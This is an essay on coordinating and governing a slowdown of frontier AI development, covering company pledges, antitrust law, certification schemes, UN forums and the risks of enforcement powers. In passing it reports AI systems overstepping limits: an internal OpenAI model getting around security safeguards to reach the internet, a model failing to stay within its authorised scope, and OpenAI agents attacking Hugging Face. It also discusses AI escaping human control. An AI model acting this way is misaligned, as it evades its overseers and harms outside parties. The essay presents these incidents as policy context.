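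On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic went public, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors accepted this latest delay, particularly because Amodei also asked Congress in the essay to bind Anthropic's rivals. The delay was partial, since smaller experiments continued (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

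### How many would have to slow together

A group of leading developers loses less by slowing down than one would by slowing down alone, because customers who want a better model have fewer places to go. Beyond the leaders, the group needs only the developers close enough behind to overtake it during the delay.

Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026 give a rough idea of how many companies would have to agree. OpenAI led Google, Anthropic and Meta by two to four points and the best Chinese company by seven. The frontier advances by about 14 points a year, so if OpenAI alone had stopped, its nearest American rival would have caught up in less than two months. If all four American companies had stopped, the best Chinese company would have caught up with the weakest of them in about two and a half months and with OpenAI in six.

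SpaceXAI would also have had to join, because it is near the frontier. Five companies, all under American law, could therefore have stopped for about two months without Chinese consent and stayed ahead. If they had halved their speed instead, the same margin would have lasted twice as long. But a group can use the margin only once. A second stop of two and a half months would have brought the best Chinese model almost level with OpenAI's.

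Agreement among most of the leading companies also makes refusal more profitable for the last one. Suppose five companies each have a fifth of the market, and any company that slows down loses half its customers to those that don't. A company that slows down alone drops from 20% to 10%, and each rival gains 2.5 points. If four slow down, the fifth goes from 20% to 60%. It would need about three times as many chips to serve those customers, which would limit its gains for a while, but it would still have a strong reason to stay out of the agreement.

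### What the companies did

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Next, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step by itself.

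Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that step within a day (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). It was the plan's quickest result and required the least sacrifice, since a developer can admit evaluators without giving up any progress. Even this promise has been awkward to keep. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the laboratories are letting evaluators in but withholding full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

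The leading American developers responded to the idea of slowing down in different ways.

| Company | What its leaders said | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed the plan | Postponed pretraining its next model from November to January |
| OpenAI | Backed pacing | Paused work on its most capable models and shelved a release |
| Google | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expressed support | Released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
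| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" | Musk added that research was unlikely to slow |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary | Delayed a model over safety and security concerns |

OpenAI slowed down more because of its own failures than because of Amodei's argument. It paused in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests (Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

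Google's releases give no sign that it slowed down to match OpenAI or Anthropic, though they do not prove that it sped up, because a company may finish training a model months before releasing it. Musk suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public while research continued, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect the public from misuse but do little about a model that escapes control inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

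Zuckerberg argued that a developer already has strong reasons to correct its models' behaviour, since customers will not buy a dangerous product (Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*). This is true of faults that customers notice, but less so of dangers that fall mostly on other people or appear before the model is on sale.

Since October the companies have moved from general support to specific proposals. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman described to employees three ideas under discussion in the industry, and doubted that all the frontier developers would agree. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared measures of progress and for better monitoring before developers cross each threshold. Eight days later OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and asked other leading developers to make the same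 commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

OpenAI suggests measuring progress using perplexity and other tests. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI has begun to publish its own figures so that others can compare. A common measure would make a joint limit easier to check, but perplexity mainly reflects what a model learns in pretraining. Much of the recent progress has come from later training, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models far more capable.

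Anthropic chose to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14 days inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that AI would need six more generations to reach the level he fears. Waiting 14 days each time would then add at most 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half.

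### An accord that asks nobody to slow down

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

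All five American developers near the frontier signed the accord, as did the company that designs most of their chips. The accord covers frontier developers better than the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, whose published lists of signatories include neither Google nor Meta. But none of the four Chinese developers signed the accord, and neither did Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which rent computing power to AI developers.

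The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. It could help a later agreement if the auditors learn to check what happens during training. For now, companies can belong to it even if they disagree about slowing down, because it sets no limit on speed or capability.

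Chinese developers had little reason to join Amodei's plan either, since it would keep American chip controls in place while the two governments discussed safety. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

Competitors that agree to slow down may break the law even if their motives are good. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a pact to restrict output or slow innovation. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his plan, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact of this kind (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *The Buist lawsuit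 credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*).

Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thinks the companies should have talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, so the law already protects such agreements.

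A common safety standard can also be illegal if it discourages companies from exceeding it. After carmakers worked together on emissions technology, the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for agreeing not to do better than the law required. AI developers might face the same charge if they agreed to do a certain amount of testing and no more.

Amodei asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

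Several critics were suspicious of the request. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted to protect themselves from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules under a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks.

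There are milder remedies than an antitrust exemption. The Justice Department can review a planned collaboration in advance and say whether it would object, and the head of its antitrust division has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Antitrust agencies could also issue guidance like their 2014 statement reassuring companies that they could share technical information about cybersecurity threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that that statement does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection.

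Companies can therefore probably share test methods and warnings with little legal risk, but agreeing on dates or capability limits, which a joint slowdown needs, is riskier. An American waiver would not remove that risk in Europe, and Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

### Binding companies that refuse

A law avoids both problems because it applies even to companies that would never have agreed, and it doesn't require companies to make a pact with each other. States such as Illinois and New York have taken this approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are much smaller than those in the EU AI Act, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

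A federal limit on the speed of AI development would bind all five American developers, including any that refused to join voluntarily. Amodei now says that law is the only way to ensure wide compliance. He wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown. Rules that the leading company helps write may favor it, so legislators would need advice from people with no stake in the result.

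American law would not bind Chinese developers working in China. If the United States leads by seven months and each new generation of models has to wait three months, the lead could last only about two generations. This estimate is pessimistic because Amodei's waiting period would restrict what a company does with a new model but would not stop all its other work.

Companies could also make conditional pledges, which take effect once named rivals have made the same promise. Like a minimum participation clause in a treaty, such a pledge would let a company sign early without losing customers while it waited. The writer Scott Alexander has asked Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and Mowshowitz also wants him to answer. Amodei has so far called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful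 AI first.

Requiring every rival to join can make a slowdown much less likely than requiring most of them. Suppose a company will slow down only if four named rivals join, and each has an independent 80% chance of joining. The chance that all four join is 41%. If any three are enough, the chance rises to 82%, but the missing company might be the one most able to take the others' customers.

A condition must also be clear enough for outsiders to tell when it has been met. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, but left the details to case-by-case agreements. A more precise pledge could raise the antitrust problem again. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using a call with analysts to tell its only rival the terms on which it would stop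 competing for customers. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same might look similar.

Suppliers and customers can put pressure on a company that is not bound by law or a pledge. Nvidia could refuse to sell chips to a reckless developer, and a cloud provider could refuse to run its training. But both usually earn more when developers race, and Google supplies computing power to its own competitors. Suppliers that jointly refused to serve a developer might also be accused of an illegal boycott. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, has welcomed "deliberate pacing", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, but a supplier would have to give up sales to enforce it.

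Insurers could charge careful developers less, but their premiums would still not reflect the full harm of the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. If the developer could pay at most $100 billion, its expected liability is only $1 billion a year, so it has little reason to spend more than that on insurance or safety.

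### Private rules across borders

Private bodies might apply common rules in several countries without waiting for a treaty. Dean Ball proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that governments authorise private organisations to certify developers that choose to take part. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Several certifiers would compete, and the government would supervise them to stop them from attracting developers by being lenient.

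Ball expects such certifiers to adapt faster than a regulator. He proposes that they examine whole companies, because models change too often to be a good basis for rules. A certifier could also pass safety information between rival companies, which might break antitrust law if they exchanged it directly.

Private rules can constrain ships even as they move between jurisdictions. Insurers generally expect a specialist society to have inspected a ship before they will cover it, and many ports turn away uninsured ships. An AI certificate could gain similar force if insurers, banks and large customers in many countries required it. But a fleet of old tankers with doubtful insurance still carries oil under sanctions, because some buyers are willing to deal with them.

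Ball's scheme would attract careful companies more easily than reckless ones. A reckless developer that thinks its models are safe expects few lawsuits, so it has less to gain from protection against them. A Chinese developer with little business in the United States would gain even less. Amodei, however, argues that complying with safety rules should not shield a company from liability. Without that protection, developers would have much less reason to seek a certificate unless their customers insisted on one.

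## What is gained and lost by waiting for every country?

National laws, company pledges and private certificates can restrain some developers without a global treaty, but they give most governments no say in the rules. The United Nations has tried since 2024 to bring every country into the discussion.

### The case for including everyone

Most countries have no frontier developer, yet they would share the harm if a system built in California or Hangzhou escaped human control. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports the UN's complaint that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in governing it. This is unfair, and it may also make the rules harder to enforce, because a government that had no part in writing them has less reason to spend money and goodwill on policing them. Resentment at such unfairness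 has already weakened the nuclear non-proliferation bargain.

Excluded states may also become havens, because a developer that wants to avoid restrictions needs only one country willing to host it. Suppose 50 countries stay outside an agreement and each has an independent 5% chance of being willing. The chance that at least one will host the developer is 92%. If only five stay outside, it falls to 23%. A country that could never build frontier AI itself can therefore still matter as a host, although a host is of little use to a developer that cannot get chips. Havens become more dangerous as training gets cheaper.

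A state also has more to lose by breaking a rule that many countries have accepted. If 180 governments have made the same promise, a state that breaks it will have trouble finding support, and it cannot easily dismiss the rule as a rival's attempt to weaken it. Chinese state media have charged that Amodei's plan is meant to curb China. That charge would be harder to make against a rule that Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa had helped to write.

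### Who takes part so far

In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the OECD. It found that seven of the UN's 193 members took part in all of them and 118 in none.

Many more governments now attend international talks on AI. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), nearly 170 states attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. That is almost nine in ten UN members. But attending does not commit a government to anything, and the groups with more specific aims are much smaller.

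| Forum | States taking part | Main result so far |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue (2026) | Nearly 170 | A call for inclusive governance |
| AI Safety Summit (2023) | 28 | An expert report on the science of AI |
| US-led statement on AI opportunity (2026) | 35 | Support for a "pro-growth" approach |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | 29 | A founding agreement |
| Pax Silica (2025) | 24, counting the EU | A non-binding declaration on supply chains |
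| Council of Europe convention (2024) | At least 19 signatories, counting the EU | One ratification by September 2026 |

The United States leads Pax Silica, and China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that no Western country and few African ones joined the Chinese organisation. None of the six sets a limit on frontier AI.

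### What the wide forums have produced

The UN has created a scientific panel as well as the Dialogue. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. A week before the Geneva meeting, the panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel may be the UN's most useful contribution to restraint, because governments that doubt the danger are more likely to believe experts from every region than an American company.

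The Dialogue showed how little the participants have in common. EJIL: Talk! compares their statements and finds that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The statements also said very little about where governments should deal with threats to peace and security. Participants agreed most on wider access to the technology. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop their own AI skills and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first.

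Including every country changes the agenda, because most governments worry more about having too little AI than about someone else having too much. Poorer countries might accept limits on frontier AI in return for access to safer systems, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian reactors to countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons. The countries that own the technology would have to pay for such a bargain.

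The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Guterres has asked for a multilateral framework by that year, but participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out that the General Assembly has authorised no sessions after the one in May.

The AI summits began more narrowly. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including China, agreed to commission a report on the state of the science. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. About 60 governments and organisations supported the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to. The summits' names also moved away from safety, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

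The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of these efforts that is a binding treaty, but it has not yet taken effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that two years after the convention opened for signature, only the European Union had ratified it. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so the convention still needs all three member-state ratifications. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. China does not appear in the Dutch government treaty database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

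The legal scholar Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls the convention "expressive hard law". States that sign gain a reputation for supporting human rights without having to change much at home. A signatory is still legally bound not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

Even if it were in force, the convention would do little to restrain frontier developers. It applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each state can choose how to deal with other private activity, and all five American developers near the frontier are private companies. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the convention to be less effective because it exempts most private-sector activity.

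### What consensus costs

In July 2026, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Even if each member had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, there would be only a 14% chance that all of them accepted it. Drafters can improve those odds by removing whatever any member objects to, but a limit on frontier AI would be among the first provisions they removed.

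Chatham House warns that the UN risks negotiating AI rules down to the lowest common denominator. It also finds that most international institutions lack the means to enforce rules on powerful states and companies, and that funding cuts have made it harder for the UN to keep up with the technology.

Delay also means that an agreement would have to restrain more capable actors. The Dialogue's first two sessions were ten months apart, which is longer than the seven months by which American models lead Chinese ones on average. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it has fallen about ninefold in the two years that the Council of Europe's convention has been awaiting ratifications.

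A universal forum also would not overcome the objections of the United States and China, which are the main obstacle. Chatham House argues that the United States sees no reason to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Signatures from another 150 countries would not change either position, although they might make both more embarrassing to hold. Chatham House thinks lasting governance may emerge only after a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse than coordination. Waiting for a crisis would be tolerable if it were a large cyberattack, but governance would come too late if the crisis were an AI that nobody could control.

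These are arguments against waiting for every country to agree before acting, and few supporters of the UN process ask for that. Baerbock herself told reporters that governments should not wait for all 193 members before protecting children from AI, and that coalitions could act first (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the Dialogue, called the risks very real but said that governments should not "stop the innovation". A country that wants to halt AI development will find little support for it in Geneva, even if it waits a long time.

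### Several bodies instead of one

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes giving different tasks to bodies with different memberships. Some would assess the science, while others would set standards, share AI's benefits or deal with security threats. Wide membership suits tasks where more participants bring more knowledge or trust, while a narrower group can move faster when a task needs shared aims or particular capabilities.

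This fits what has happened so far, but the Carnegie Endowment acknowledges drawbacks. Nobody is in charge, so the bodies may duplicate each other's work and leave gaps. Dissatisfied governments can also set up rival bodies or choose whichever existing one suits them. Participants in the Brookings discussion worried that Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization could divide countries into an American and a Chinese camp. A country that joins a camp to get chips or models may find it harder to support a common limit later.

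In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (2025), the legal scholar Judit Bayer suggests a single global organisation of states and companies that would work only to prevent AI catastrophes. Its treaty would leave out human rights and any other values on which members disagree. That would avoid the quarrel seen in Geneva, though members would still have to agree that such catastrophes are possible.

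Bayer argues that international bodies are effective only if they control something others need, as the International Monetary Fund controls loans. The organisation she proposes would control the interfaces through which advanced models connect to other software, and could suspend a developer's access. This might limit the harm from models in public use. It would not stop a company from training a dangerous model, and Bayer concedes that a superintelligence without such a connection could still act through people. Chips are a better point of control for limiting training, and only a few countries control them.

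### Would a lasting halt need a world government?

A more serious objection is that even if every government could agree, enforcement might require dangerous powers. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would probably need a "worldwide police state" to keep it from failing in the long run. Research might move to countries with weaker rules, and better methods might eventually let someone build human-level AI on a personal computer. Enforcement would then have to reach every country and perhaps every home. Another participant, Nora Belrose, feared that a global government with such powers could become a permanent tyranny.

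Barnett said he would accept that trade-off if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he found the existing arguments for that too abstract. He also thought ordinary regulation might achieve a 50-year pause, so he mainly objects to an indefinite halt.

Jeffrey Heninger replies in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that societies have stopped progress in single fields for decades without any such power. His main example is nuclear energy, which American officials in 1973 expected to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. Regulators then kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomic, and no reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. Nuclear power has supplied about a fifth of American electricity since the late 1980s. Research slowed elsewhere too, and countries that still build reactors mostly use designs from before 1970.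 Heninger also cites geoengineering, where opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even research, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which regulation has made very rare.

His reason is that innovation depends on a few places with money, skilled people and stable laws. A centre crushed by regulation usually does not reappear in a country with looser rules. Copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one, so he thinks governments can prevent an invention more easily than they can prevent its spread.

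Heninger's examples are good evidence against the claim that any long ban leads to tyranny, but they are less convincing about AI. Americans could burn coal and gas instead of building reactors, and France could keep building them without endangering Americans. AI research also already has two leading centres, the United States and China, so if only one stopped, research could continue in the other. Heninger's argument works best for an agreement that covers both, since a third centre would then have to start from much less.

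Barnett and Heninger disagree most about how fast methods would improve during a pause. A training run that used as much compute as Grok 4 would take a single H100 about 16,000 years. If the compute needed fell threefold every year, after ten years one H100 could achieve the same result in 100 days, and no inspector could hope to find every such chip. If it fell by only a tenth each year as money and talent left the field, reaching that point would take about 104 years. Heninger expects a dramatic slowdown of this kind, though its size is uncertain.

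Most of Heninger's cases lasted about 50 years, and he admits that they are weak evidence about whether a restriction could last a thousand years. He thinks each generation would have to persuade the next that the restriction was worth keeping. A police state would face the same problem, because it could not last once its own elite stopped believing in it.

### Who would hold the power to stop others?

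Restraining AI development could concentrate power dangerously even without creating a world government. Carlsmith points out that within a country, a regulator can approve a technology without owning it, as the American aviation authority certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Rival states have no neutral regulator to do this. If an international body had to approve the next stage of AI development, its staff would need to see each project's most valuable secrets, and the United States would assume that Chinese staff were passing them on. Every additional member government would add another possible leak. The easiest ways to avoid this problem are to merge the projects into one or to let the strongest country decide, and either would leave very few people in charge of the most powerful AI.

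Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips alone. A longer halt would also require controlling research, and he finds the surveillance needed to check that nobody anywhere was secretly improving the methods much more frightening. A short halt therefore needs less intrusive powers than a long one, which is another reason to agree in advance on how the time will be used.

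An unrestrained race can also concentrate power, and Carlsmith notes that this gives even governments that doubt the danger of uncontrolled AI a reason to join a halt. Those governments may well fear that someone else will control a superintelligence.

A small coalition that polices outsiders avoids part of Barnett's objection. It needs no world parliament or global police, its members keep their own laws, and any of them can leave. As long as it only refuses to sell chips, it isn't governing anyone, because countries are free to decide what they export, and outsiders can still try to make their own chips.

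The objection applies more strongly to a smaller coalition once withholding chips is no longer enough. If the coalition then inspects, sabotages or bombs projects in other countries, as MIRI's draft would allow as a last resort, it exercises much the same power as a world government over people who have no vote in it. A universal body could abuse that power too, but the governments it ruled would at least have a say in its decisions.

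The risk of a smaller coalition depends largely on whether its members follow their own rules. Carlsmith is most concerned about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI to gain military dominance and then enforces restraint on everyone else. Amodei's entente is closer to this than MIRI's draft, whose limits would also bind the United States and China.

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and setting an expiry date for the powers. A coalition could also let any country join on published terms, and could leave the UN's scientific panel to judge how serious the danger is, so the enforcers do not decide alone when their powers are needed. But with an expiry date, a patient holdout would know how long to wait, and any member whose consent was needed for renewal could end the restraint by refusing.
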